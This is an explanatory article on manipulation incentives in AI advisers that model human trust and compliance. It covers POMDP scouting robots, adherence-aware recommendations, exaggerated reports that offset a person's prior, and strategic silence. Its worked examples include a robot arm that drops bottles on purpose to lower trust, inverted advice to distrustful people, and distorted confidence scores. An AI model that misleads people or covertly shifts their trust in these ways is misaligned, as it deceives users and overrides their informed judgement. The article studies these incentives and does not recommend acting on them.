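# Manipulation incentives of AI advisers that model human trust and reliance

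## Advice, trust and planning under uncertainty

An AI adviser is a program or robot that recommends actions to a person who makes the final decision. Some advisers choose their recommendations using a model of how much the person trusts them, when the person will follow a recommendation, and how current advice will affect the person's response to later advice. This model can make the advice more useful, but it can also create a manipulation incentive, which is an expected gain from recommending something other than the action the adviser rates best, or from raising or lowering the person's trust.

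Much of the research uses a scouting robot as its example. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, had people search the buildings of a simulated town with a robot that entered each one first, scanned it for gunmen and chemicals, and declared it safe or unsafe. The person then chose whether to put on protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and about as long to take off. The robot could protect its teammate only through the effect of its report on this choice. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the simulation, and the team had to restart the town.

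*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) assigns a time in seconds to every outcome of a similar task. Searching a building takes 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour. A person who meets gunmen in light armour loses another 20 seconds to injury, while heavy armour prevents injury. Half the buildings hold gunmen, and the robot is right 70 percent of the time.

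### Trust and reliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which the person acts on the agent's recommendations. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour, but other factors can prevent trust from leading to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because they lack the time to switch it on or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

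The difference matters to any adviser that infers trust from behaviour. In the armour experiment, the fitted model put the chance of moving to high trust above 91 percent when the robot recommended heavy armour. Akash and colleagues attribute this to caution, since participants lose 4 seconds by wearing heavy armour needlessly but 20 by being injured. In such data, a careful person who would have worn the heavy armour anyway looks the same as one who trusts the robot.

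People can rely on automation too much or too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance misuse, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions, and called neglect or underuse of automation disuse. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. If gunmen occupied one building in a hundred, and a scout checked each building with 70 percent accuracy, about 98 percent of its warnings would be false. Lee and See describe examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

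Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities (overtrust) may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them (distrust) may lead to disuse. The armour task shows that overall accuracy is a poor guide to the right level of trust. When the robot recommends light armour, a 30 percent chance of gunmen remains, so a person who follows the advice loses 9 seconds on average (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), compared with 7 for wearing heavy armour. A person who never follows this recommendation is making good decisions, and it would be a mistake to count the refusals as disuse.

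The robot in the experiment recommended light armour whenever it read "no gunmen", without weighing the consequences of each choice. An adviser that weighed them would prefer light armour only when the chance of gunmen was below 20 percent. Frank advice means recommending the action that the adviser itself judges best, so a frank adviser would recommend light armour below that threshold and heavy armour above it.

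### States, rewards and policies

Researchers usually model such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes an MDP as a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. For the scout, the state might include whether the building holds gunmen, how much the person trusts the robot and how many buildings remain. The action is the recommendation, and the reward is the negative of the time spent.

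This set-up treats the person's choice of armour as part of the transition and reward functions rather than as the decision of a second planner, much as a planner for a wheeled robot accounts for the chance that it rolls too far. The planner compares recommendations by their outcomes after the person reacts. A recommendation need not match the robot's own estimate of which armour is better unless a designer writes that requirement into the reward.

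A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The best policy maximises the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of a state under that policy satisfies

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a second saved ten buildings from now counts about a third as much as a second saved now. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret $\gamma$ as a survival probability, so the planner behaves as if the task had a 10 percent chance of ending after each step.

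Trust enters through the sum on the right. In the armour task, trust saves no time by itself, but a state with more trust (or, in some models, less) may save time at later buildings, and a planner with a high discount factor will give up some time now to reach that state. At the last building of a mission with a fixed end, the sum disappears, so the best recommendation for the same building can differ between the start and end of the mission.

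### Hidden trust and beliefs

An MDP planner sees the state exactly, and no robot sees trust. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$ for the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The planner keeps a belief $b$, a probability for every possible state, and revises it after each step:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

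The sum adjusts the old belief for whatever may have changed, the factor $O$ weights the result by the new evidence, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The scout can apply the rule to sensor readings to estimate the danger and to the person's responses to estimate trust.

Akash and colleagues estimated the numbers for trust from the behaviour of 196 participants. In their model a new participant has high trust with probability 0.8714 and low trust with probability 0.1286. People with high trust agree with a recommendation 97.87 percent of the time, people with low trust 0.29 percent. Suppose the robot recommends light armour and the participant puts on heavy. If trust did not change during the exchange, the robot's new belief is

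$$\Pr(\text{high}\mid\text{refusal})=\frac{0.8714\times0.0213}{0.8714\times0.0213+0.1286\times0.9971}\approx0.13.$$

One refusal lowers the estimated probability of high trust from 87 percent to 13 percent, while agreement would have raised it above 99.9 percent. The difference is so large because, in the fitted model, people with high trust almost always agree and people with low trust almost never do. If those agreement rates were 80 and 40 percent instead, the same refusal would lower the estimate only to about 69 percent. The response rates that designers assume or fit therefore affect a good deal how quickly an adviser concludes that it has lost someone's trust.

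Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. A recommendation can do both. It affects which armour the person wears, and their response reveals something about their trust in the adviser. That trust may then change once they find out whether the advice was good.

### The parts of a trust-aware planner

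Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, divide the job of such a planner into three tasks. The planner estimates trust using a trust dynamics model, which is a rule for how trust changes after each interaction. It uses a model of behaviour to predict what the person will do at a given level of trust, and it chooses the action that best serves its objective.

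*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) uses simple dynamics in which trust is either high or low. Trust depends on its previous level, what the person did in the last trial, whether the robot delivered successfully, and how the robot responded afterwards. The behaviour model then uses trust and the complexity of the delivery to give the probability that the person lets the robot deliver rather than doing the job by hand. For an adviser, the corresponding quantity is the compliance rate, the probability that the person follows a given recommendation. The model must also include a fallback policy, which describes what the person does when they don't follow the recommendation. Guo and colleagues tested two fallback policies on a simulated scout, one in which a distrustful person ignores the advice and one in which that person does the opposite.

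Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020), built a complete model for a robot arm that clears a table while a person watches and may step in. The robot acts instead of advising, but the person makes the final decision. The researchers learned the models of trust dynamics and human behaviour from data on 222 people, who reported their trust on a seven-point scale. The human-robot team earns 1 point when the robot clears a bottle, 2 for a can of fish and 3 for a wine glass. It loses nothing if the robot drops a bottle, 4 points if it drops a can and 9 if it breaks a glass. The team scores zero for any object that the person takes over.

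When the robot is reliable, the best plan starts with the bottles, because people let it handle them even at low trust, and moves to the glass once trust has grown. When the robot is likely to break the glass, the best plan can include dropping bottles on purpose. The team gains points on average from letting the robot try the glass only if it succeeds more than 75 percent of the time. At 50 percent, the team expects to lose 3 points, whereas it would lose none if the person stepped in. If one deliberately dropped bottle were enough to make the person step in, the team would give up 1 point to save 3. This behaviour came out of the optimisation; Chen and colleagues did not program it by hand.

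An adviser can use the same models of trust and behaviour in opposite ways, depending on its objective. In a study by Akash and colleagues, a robot scout could give a bare report, a report with a danger gauge, or both with seven thermal images from inside the building. In most situations, the display with images was the most likely to move a person from high trust to low, because people could see for themselves that a recommendation was faulty. When the robot advised light armour after a reliable recommendation, the bare report was best at keeping trust high. An objective that rewarded agreement would favour withholding the images in that case. Akash and colleagues' objective penalised wrong armour choices and slow decisions, so it could favour showing evidence that led people to reject bad advice.

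Leaving the person's reactions out of the plan also causes problems, because planners with a fixed model of people perform worse as people's view of the robot changes. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, a 2026 paper, describes a robot controller that addresses this. The controller balances long-term influence against predictability, since controllers built only for influence can behave erratically and lose people's trust. In a user study, people trusted it more than influence-only controllers, and it avoided the loss in task performance seen with trust-only methods.

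### From incentive to manipulation

An AI adviser has a manipulation incentive if, under its objective, it would gain in expectation from misleading a person or from shifting their trust or reliance as a means to reward. An adviser may have this incentive without manipulating anyone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes possible notions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

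Informally, Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. A system may never act on one, because it had too little data or training, lacked the capacity, or settled on a policy that is good but not the best. Incentives also depend on power and time. A system that barely affects people has little to gain from trying to change them, and one that plans over many steps has more opportunities than one that plans over a single step. (Causal diagrams give a more formal test of whether a path to reward runs through a person.)

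They say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves its objective. They make no claim about minds or moral status. The condition separates a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a harmful message that a system sends once while trying out random actions. Intent is hard to verify in a language model, whose workings are mostly opaque. It is much easier to verify in a POMDP planner, because the designers wrote down the model of trust that the algorithm searches through.

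Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues regard it as a likely prerequisite for manipulation. Someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully accept it and coerced if they don't. Harm is the most contested axis, because it needs a baseline. One proposal compares how the person fares with how they would have fared without the action, but people change anyway, and many changes are good. For example, a tutoring program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises must have an incentive to change its students' beliefs in order to be useful.

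The robot that drops bottles shows that behaviour can count as manipulative on some axes and not on others. The robot has the incentive, and its planner chooses the drop for its effect on trust, which satisfies the planning notion of intent. The drop is also covert if the person takes it for an accident, and Chen and colleagues assumed that people would not expect the robot to deceive them on purpose. Yet the person ends up better off by the team's own score. Those who think manipulation must do harm could call this a nudge, though Carroll and colleagues note the objection that even beneficial influence of this sort may override a person's autonomy or deliberation.

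### Why a shared goal does not remove the incentive

An adviser can manipulate a person without having a conflict of interest such as a sales commission. The robot scout studied by Guo and colleagues has a reward that depends on the person's health and the team's time, both of which matter to the person too. Manipulation still appears when the robot assumes that a distrustful person will do the opposite of what it recommends. The shared goal covers outcomes but not the honesty of the recommendation, so it favours a misleading recommendation if the planner predicts that this will produce the better outcome.

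In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove results about when an assistant with the same reward as the person would choose an action that gives the person less information than another action with otherwise equal effects. They find three reasons for doing so. The assistant may know something that it can convey only through what it hides. It may hide information to learn the person's preferences from the choice they then make. Or the person may make worse decisions with full information than with less.

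An adviser can usually state what it knows and ask what the person wants, which should weaken the first two reasons. Emmons and colleagues prove that an adviser no longer needs to hide information to learn a person's preferences once the person can communicate them. The problem of worse decisions remains for a person who follows the Boltzmann model of choice, choosing better options more often but making more mistakes when the options are close in value.

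Suppose heavy armour is always the better choice, by 1 second in half the buildings and by 9 seconds in the rest, and that a person who sees an advantage of $m$ seconds picks the wrong armour with probability $1/(1+e^m)$. If the assistant reports only the average advantage of 5 seconds, the person errs in under 1 percent of buildings. If it reports the exact figure for each building, the person errs in 27 percent of the buildings where the advantage is 1 second and almost never in the others, and the expected loss is about four times as large. An assistant with the same goal as the person would therefore report the average instead of the exact figures.

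Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated, though less certain, beliefs. But few people who take advice from a machine know its policy. Trust-aware planners usually model the person as responding to successes and failures in a fixed way, without considering why the adviser said what it did, so the planner can predict that a misleading recommendation will work.

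## How partial compliance changes the best advice

In the simplest version of the problem, the adviser shares the person's goal and cannot change how often the person follows its advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe this case with a compliance rate $\theta$ and a fallback policy. If $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ is the policy the adviser recommends and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the fallback, the person's actual behaviour is the mixture

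$$\pi_{\text{eff}}=\theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}}+(1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}.$$

With $\theta=0.7$, a doctor prescribes the recommended treatment 70 percent of the time and otherwise prescribes as before. Compliance can be much lower in practice. In one field experiment, merchants overrode a decision tool 71 percent of the time.

The formula does not model why people depart from the advice. It fits someone who decides at random at each step whether to follow it, and does so with average probability $\theta$. It also gives the best recommendations when compliance can take any value from $\theta$ to 1 and is assumed to take the most damaging one. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave open whether it works for someone whose random choice persists from step to step, such as a person who follows either all of the advice or none of it.

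### Reduction to an ordinary MDP

For a fixed $\theta$, let $Q(s,a)$ be the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ plus the discounted value of what follows, and let $Q(s,\pi_{\text{base}})$ be the same quantity for the fallback. The value of a state under the best advice satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_a\big[\theta\,Q(s,a)+(1-\theta)\,Q(s,\pi_{\text{base}})\big].$$

This adherence-aware MDP is an ordinary MDP in which each recommendation has the rewards and transitions of the mixture, so standard algorithms can solve it. The adviser never needs to randomise, because some deterministic policy is always optimal.

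Only the first term in the brackets depends on the recommendation. For any $\theta$ above zero, the best recommendation is therefore the action with the highest $Q$. Compliance affects the choice only through the value of later states, where the person may again ignore the advice. A one-step problem has no later states, so frank advice is always best. The same is true of a series of unrelated problems, such as treating patients who arrive independently.

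In the armour task, for example, if the chance of gunmen is 10 percent, the expected time loss is 5 seconds with light armour and 7 with heavy armour. If a person wears heavy armour whenever they ignore the robot, recommending light armour saves an average of $2\theta$ seconds, where $\theta$ is the compliance rate. A lower compliance rate reduces the saving but never makes heavy armour the better recommendation.

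### When later steps depend on compliance

Suppose a safe option yields 5. A risky option yields nothing at first but leads to a second choice, which yields 10 if the person follows the adviser there and −10 if they don't. If the person follows the adviser with probability $\theta$, the risky option has an expected value of $10\theta-10(1-\theta)=20\theta-10$, which is more than 5 only if $\theta$ is above 0.75. The adviser should recommend the risky option to someone who always follows advice. For someone who follows it 60 percent of the time, the risky option is worth only 2, so the adviser should recommend the safe one.

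Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this pattern is general. The best advice stays the same over a range of compliance rates and then jumps at a threshold. When $\theta$ is close enough to 1, the adviser can ignore partial compliance. Recommending the fallback is optimal when $\theta$ is close enough to 0.

The thresholds depend heavily on the operator's fallback. In one simulation, a machine wears out unless its operator repairs it. If the fallback is never to repair it, the full-compliance advice is optimal only when $\theta$ is at least 0.88, and at lower rates it can lose 13 percent of the achievable return. If the fallback is to repair the machine once it has broken, the largest loss is 4 percent.

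The damage from overlooking partial compliance has no general limit. In an example that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet interpret as a new medical treatment, switching to the treatment brings an extra reward of 0.1 and then requires a second decision. The right decision yields a reward of 1 per period forever, the same as existing practice, but the doctor's habitual choice gives −1 per period forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, existing practice is worth about 98. If an adviser recommends the new treatment to a doctor who follows advice 90 percent of the time, the expected value drops to about 80. The recommendation helps only doctors who follow advice more than 99.9 percent of the time, and the possible loss grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

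An adviser that adjusts for compliance never makes the person worse off than the fallback if its model is right. Its best achievable return also never falls as $\theta$ rises, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet conclude that trying to increase compliance is always beneficial. Their adviser has no way to increase compliance, but an adviser that did could gain from raising the person's reliance.

At $\theta=0.6$, recommending the safe option is honest because it is the better choice for this person, given what they are likely to do next. But someone who takes the recommendation as a judgment of the options themselves will wrongly conclude that the risky one is worse. The adviser loses nothing by explaining that the risky option is better for anyone who will also follow its advice at the next step. A person who learns this can decide to follow that advice and get 10 instead of 5.

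The adviser may be wrong about $\theta$. If it knows only a range, it gets the best worst-case result by assuming the lowest rate in that range. With a range from 0.6 to 0.9, it would recommend the safe option, even though someone with $\theta = 0.9$ could expect 8 from the risky one.

### Options people are more likely to take

Compliance can also depend on what the adviser recommends. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that a doctor may accept a drug dose close to the usual one more readily than a very different dose. The problem is still an ordinary MDP if each action $a$ has its own compliance rate $\theta_a$, but recommending the best action can now give a lower expected reward, even in a single step. For example, if the fallback is worth nothing, recommending an option worth 10 that people accept 30 percent of the time yields 3 on average, while recommending one worth 8 that they accept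 90 percent of the time yields 7.2.

The better recommendation depends on how well the person does alone. Recommending an option worth $v_a$ adds $\theta_a(v_a-v_{\text{base}})$ to the value of the person's own choice, $v_{\text{base}}$, so the more acceptable option is the better recommendation only if $v_{\text{base}}$ is less than 7. If $v_{\text{base}}$ is 7.5, the adviser should recommend the best option, even though the person will ignore it most of the time.

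An adviser that presents the option worth 8 as the best one misleads the person about its own judgement. Much of its incentive to do this comes from being limited to one recommendation. Suppose it instead names the better option and offers the other as a second choice. The 30 percent who accept the better option get 10. Another 60 percent get 8, assuming that everyone who accepts the better option would also have accepted the lesser one. The average is then 7.8, which beats the misleading recommendation, provided that hearing about the better option doesn't put people off the other.

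Someone who discovers the rule learns that "recommended" means "the most useful thing you were likely to accept". They may ask what the adviser left out, or give its recommendations less weight. In the example, recommending the better option alone becomes worthwhile only if compliance with the lesser option falls from 90 percent to below 37.5 percent. An adviser concerned only with this decision could therefore keep misleading people who had become quite suspicious.

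### Staying silent

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, let the adviser stay silent, in which case the person follows their fallback. Because constant advice can be annoying, they subtract a penalty $\beta$ from the reward each time the adviser makes a recommendation. They prove that the adviser then speaks only if advising now and acting optimally afterwards is worth at least $\beta$ more than staying silent for the rest of the task.

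They tested this in a game where a simulated player steers a bird across a grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. The player had a 70 percent chance of following advice to climb steeply and a 90 percent chance of following other advice. With $\beta=0.3$, the adviser mostly left a star-chasing player alone where there were many stars and hardly any walls, and mostly left a cautious player alone in the stretch that was almost all walls.

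An adviser's silence can also mislead. Chen, Li and colleagues give two situations in which the adviser has no need to speak: when the person is already doing well, and when the person is doing badly but is unlikely to listen. Someone who takes silence as approval will be badly wrong in the second case. Knowing the adviser's rule for when to speak helps only a little, since the person still can't tell which case they are in.

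The two models also treat refusal differently. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, a person who disregards the advice returns to the fallback, which may happen to be the recommended action. In the model with silence, refusing means choosing something other than the recommended action, so a recommendation can make an action less likely. Suppose someone left alone would take a harmful action half the time, but would follow a recommendation to take it only 30 percent of the time. Recommending the harmful action is then better than silence, and better than recommending the only alternative unless the person would follow that advice more than 70 percent of the time. Recommending the harmful action for this reason is deceptive, and it would fail with a person who knew the reason.

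Even sincere advice can do harm, because people may follow it when it is wrong. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) trained a system to show an AI's prediction only where it was likely to reduce the person's errors. They prove that when the system can show advice only a limited number of times, the best rule is to show it where it is expected to reduce errors most, and never where it is expected to increase them. On data about spotting fraudulent emails, people were right about 79 percent of the time without advice, 76 percent with advice on every email, and 81 percent with selective advice.

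In two further studies with 545 participants, the system chose when to advise some people, and others chose when to ask. On noisy images, accuracy was 80 percent when the system chose and 77 percent when people did. Accuracy on emails did not differ significantly. People who got unrequested advice about emails followed it 85 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for those who had asked. Some of that gap may arise because people ask when they are already prepared to listen, but it suggests that an adviser should not assume the same compliance rate in both situations.

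### Exaggerating to offset a prior

People often combine advice with their own estimate instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Suppose someone believes a quantity is 100 and gives the adviser's number a weight of one half, while the adviser knows the true value is 120. If the adviser reports 120, the person settles on 110, so the adviser must report 140 to bring them to 120.

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, derive the general rule. Their decision maker has a prior mean $\mu_0$ and weights each source by its perceived precision. If $r_A$ is the perceived precision of the adviser relative to the prior, and nobody else gives advice, the number that brings the decision to a target $r$ is

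$$S_A=r+\frac{r-\mu_0}{r_A}.$$

In the example, $r_A=1$, so the adviser has to report 140. If the person gave the advice a weight of only one fifth ($r_A=0.25$), the adviser would have to report 200. The less the person trusts the adviser, the further its report must be from the truth.

Unlike an adviser who recommends the safe option to someone who may not follow through, this adviser reports a number it does not believe, although the person ends up with the correct answer. The correction also removes the person's own estimate from the result, because the decision lands on the adviser's target whatever they believed beforehand. That is useful if the adviser is right and the person has discounted it unfairly. But if the person's prior contained information that the adviser lacked, the decision loses that information. The formula also doesn't require the target to be true, since Liu and Sinchaisri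 allow $r$ to be an institution's own objective.

Exaggeration stops working once the person learns to correct for it. Someone who knows the rule reads 140 as 120, averages that with 100 and gets 110 again. The adviser would then need to report 180, and later 260, once the person had learned to correct for that too. Liu and Sinchaisri rule this out by assuming that the decision maker takes each recommendation as an honest but noisy signal.

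Exaggerating an AI's confidence can improve the decisions of people who only partly follow its advice. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) modelled when people revise an answer after advice and by how much. They used the model to find the distortion of the AI's stated confidence that would most improve people's final answers, without changing which answer the AI recommended. In trials with US participants, accuracy rose on nearly all of the four tasks. Among UK participants, who did two of the tasks, accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher than with undistorted advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead users and do not propose it for practical use. They also assumed that people would not adapt to the AI over time.

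Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Their participants identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. When the AI displayed an average confidence of 80 percent, its advice improved people's accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 12 when it displayed 70 percent. The quality of the advice probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Vodrahalli and colleagues' advice was right 78 to 90 percent of the time, clearly more often than their participants were alone, and the gains were larger on the tasks where it was more accurate. Getting people to rely more on an adviser helps only if the adviser is much more accurate than they are.

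Li and colleagues also found that only 26 percent of participants noticed the AI's overconfidence unaided. In a second experiment, the researchers told people about it and gave feedback on the AI's answers, and 74 percent recognised it. These participants trusted the AI's predictions and confidence scores less, and more often rejected correct advice. The same information and feedback did not significantly reduce trust in an AI with accurate confidence scores, so the loss of trust seems to come from learning about the overconfidence. Participants who were told about the overconfidence had no better final results than those who were not.

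### When the person consults a second AI

Liu and Sinchaisri's main subject is an adviser whose listener may also ask a personal AI assistant. The adviser can often predict the assistant's answer, for instance by putting the question to the same system, but doesn't know whether the person will ask. Let $p$ be the probability that they do, $S_P$ the assistant's answer, and $t$ the influence of the assistant relative to the adviser and the prior combined. The best report gains a third term:

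$$S_A=r+\frac{r-\mu_0}{r_A}+\Delta\,(r-S_P),\qquad \Delta=\Big(1+\frac1{r_A}\Big)\frac{pt}{(1-p)(1+t)^2+p}.$$

The adviser pushes in the opposite direction from the assistant's error. Suppose the assistant will answer 90 and the person gives equal weight to the assistant, the adviser and their own prior of 100, so that $t=0.5$. If the person always consults the assistant, the adviser should report 170, since the average of 100, 170 and 90 is 120. If they consult it half the time, the best report is about 149. The person's estimate is then wrong in both cases, at about 125 without the assistant and 113 with it.

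No single number can be right both when the person consults the assistant and when they don't. The remaining expected error is zero if the person never or always consults the assistant, and in this example it peaks when they do so 60 percent of the time. Greater trust in the assistant always increases the error, but it does not always increase the exaggeration, because an adviser with very little influence gains little by exaggerating more.

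Liu and Sinchaisri tested a simple version of this adjustment on 69 people in an online forecasting game. In some rounds, the main adviser's number missed the true outcome by as much as the personal AI's, but in the opposite direction. Participants did not know about this policy. Their average error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 when the adviser's number was unadjusted, but the difference was too uncertain to show a benefit (the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5). The policy would have removed the error if people had averaged the two recommendations, but in earlier rounds they had given about a third of the weight to their own first guess. The researchers also used the true outcome to construct the advice, which a real adviser would not know.

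A designer could discourage such exaggeration by penalising the distance between the adviser's report and its actual estimate. Liu and Sinchaisri show that this penalty moves the best report part of the way back towards the estimate. With no second AI and a suitable penalty, the adviser in the first example would report 130 instead of 140, leaving the person at 115. If the adviser must report its exact estimate, it can no longer exaggerate, but it can still gain by raising its perceived credibility, for example through a certificate or an added explanation, whether or not it deserves more trust.

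### Learning how people respond

So far the adviser has known how people respond. When it has to learn this, its starting assumption affects what it can find out. The learning algorithm of Chen, Li and colleagues begins as if the person followed all advice and lowers its estimate as refusals accumulate. In the example with the risky option, it would recommend that option at first, which would leave people who don't follow through somewhat worse off but let the adviser learn who they are. An adviser that starts by assuming the person won't follow through would recommend the safe option and might never see how the person handles the second choice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that the adviser also cannot tell whether the person followed a recommendation when it matches the fallback.

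*Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about what people do when they depart from the advice. Its algorithm uses records of past recommendations and actions, with random noise added to protect individual records, to search for the recommendation with the lowest expected loss. If non-compliance has a known limit, the algorithm can discard some options before it uses any records. Suppose losses run from 0 to 10 and people depart from advice at most 20 percent of the time. A recommendation with a loss of 2 when followed then has an average loss of at most 3.6, while one with a loss of 6 when followed has an average loss of at least 4.8, so the algorithm can rule out the second.

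In simulations of one car following another, the method did better than advice that ignored compliance. Such a method can also learn to exaggerate without anyone intending it. If drivers consistently brake less than the system advises, the recommendation with the lowest expected loss will call for more braking than is needed. The method's guarantees assume that people responded in the same way throughout the period covered by the records, which may no longer hold once drivers notice that the advice is too strong.

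Pulick and Carpenter (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, drop the assumption of a fixed response. In their model, an app recommends treatments daily, and the patient's capacity to engage with treatment depends on both past recommendations and past adherence. For some types of patient, simple rules that don't plan ahead work well enough. For others, an algorithm that planned for these effects had worst-case losses between a third and a half of the next-best method's. In a model like this, recommending an easier treatment can be better than recommending a more effective one if it keeps the patient engaged.

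## A simulated robot that expects distrust to lead to disuse or defiance

A treatment app that wears its patients out changes how they respond to later advice. In a simulation by Guo and colleagues, a scouting robot also changes how people respond to later advice, but it does so through their trust, which rises when a recommendation turns out right and falls when it turns out wrong. The robot's best policy is manipulative if people who distrust it do the opposite of what it recommends, and mostly frank if they ignore its recommendations.

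### The mission and its costs

The team searches 15 sites in turn. For each site, the simulation draws a danger level between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and places a threat there with that probability. The person has only an intelligence report that estimates the danger. The robot scans the site, gets a more accurate estimate, and recommends wearing protective gear or going without it. The team loses some health and time in every outcome, and in the reward a unit of lost time matters one fifth as much as a unit of lost health.

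| | With gear | Without gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 1 health, 300 time (total cost 61) | 100 health, 50 time (total cost 110) |
| No threat | 0 health, 250 time (total cost 50) | 0 health, 30 time (total cost 6) |

If the chance of a threat is $p$, the average loss is $50+11p$ with gear and $6+104p$ without it. Gear is the better choice once $p$ exceeds about 0.47. At $p=0.8$, the average loss is 58.8 with gear and 89.2 without it.

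### Trust as two counts

The trust dynamics model comes from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020). It treats trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Here $\alpha$ represents the person's accumulated good experience with the robot and $\beta$ the bad. Expected trust is $t=\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. In the simulation, a recommendation succeeds if the robot advises gear and the building contained a threat, or advises no gear and it contained none. Each success adds 10 to $\alpha$, and each failure adds 20 to $\beta$.

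Someone with $\alpha=\beta=50$ has an expected trust of 0.5. A success raises it to 60/110, or 0.545, while a failure lowers it to 50/120, or 0.417. After enough experience to raise both parameters to 500, the same success would raise trust only to 0.505, and the same failure would lower it only to 0.490. A robot therefore has the most influence over trust early on.

Guo and Yang fitted the model to 39 people who worked with four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Its predictions missed the ratings by 0.072 on average, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. For most people, a failure did affect trust more than a success. Some participants did not fit the model. One group's trust swung up and down, and four people reported almost no trust throughout.

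If a robot is right a fraction $r$ of the time, the gains of 10 and 20 move trust towards $r/(2-r)$ in the long run, so the robot has to be right more than two thirds of the time to keep trust above one half. In this mission, even a robot with a perfect estimate of the danger would be right only 75 percent of the time, because a site with a danger level of 0.6 is empty in four cases out of ten. Trust in an honest and highly competent robot would therefore settle at about 0.6.

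The robot can't observe trust directly, but it knows the two counts because they depend only on whether past recommendations matched the outcomes, which it sees. The pair $(\alpha,\beta)$ is the robot's whole belief about trust, so the POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are pairs of counts. After ten sites there are only eleven possible pairs, one for each number of successes, and a computer can easily work backwards from the last site. The drawback is that refusals don't affect the robot's estimate of trust. In the armour experiment described earlier, one refusal was enough to change that estimate drastically, whereas here a person could refuse ten recommendations in a row without changing it.

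### A single recommendation

In both behaviour models, the person follows a recommendation with probability $t$. In the disuse model, a person who doesn't follow it uses their own judgement and wears the gear with a probability equal to the danger level in the intelligence report. In the reverse psychology model, a person who doesn't follow it does the opposite.

Suppose the right action is worth $v$, the wrong one $v-\Delta$, and the person's own choice $u$ on average. Under disuse, frank advice gains over inverted advice (recommending the action that the robot judges worse)

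$$\big[tv+(1-t)u\big]-\big[t(v-\Delta)+(1-t)u\big]=t\Delta.$$

The person's own choice cancels out, since it doesn't depend on the advice. Frank advice is never worse. Under reverse psychology the advice matters even to someone who rejects it, and the difference becomes

$$\big[tv+(1-t)(v-\Delta)\big]-\big[t(v-\Delta)+(1-t)v\big]=(2t-1)\Delta.$$

This is negative whenever trust is below 0.5. For example, at a site with a threat probability of 0.8, a person with a trust of 0.3 wears the gear 30 percent of the time if the robot recommends it, and the expected cost is $0.3\times58.8+0.7\times89.2$, or about 80. If the robot recommends going without, the person wears the gear 70 percent of the time and the expected cost falls to about 68. For a disuse-type person whose intelligence report also gives 0.8, the expected cost is about 63 if the robot recommends the gear and 72 if it recommends going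 without.

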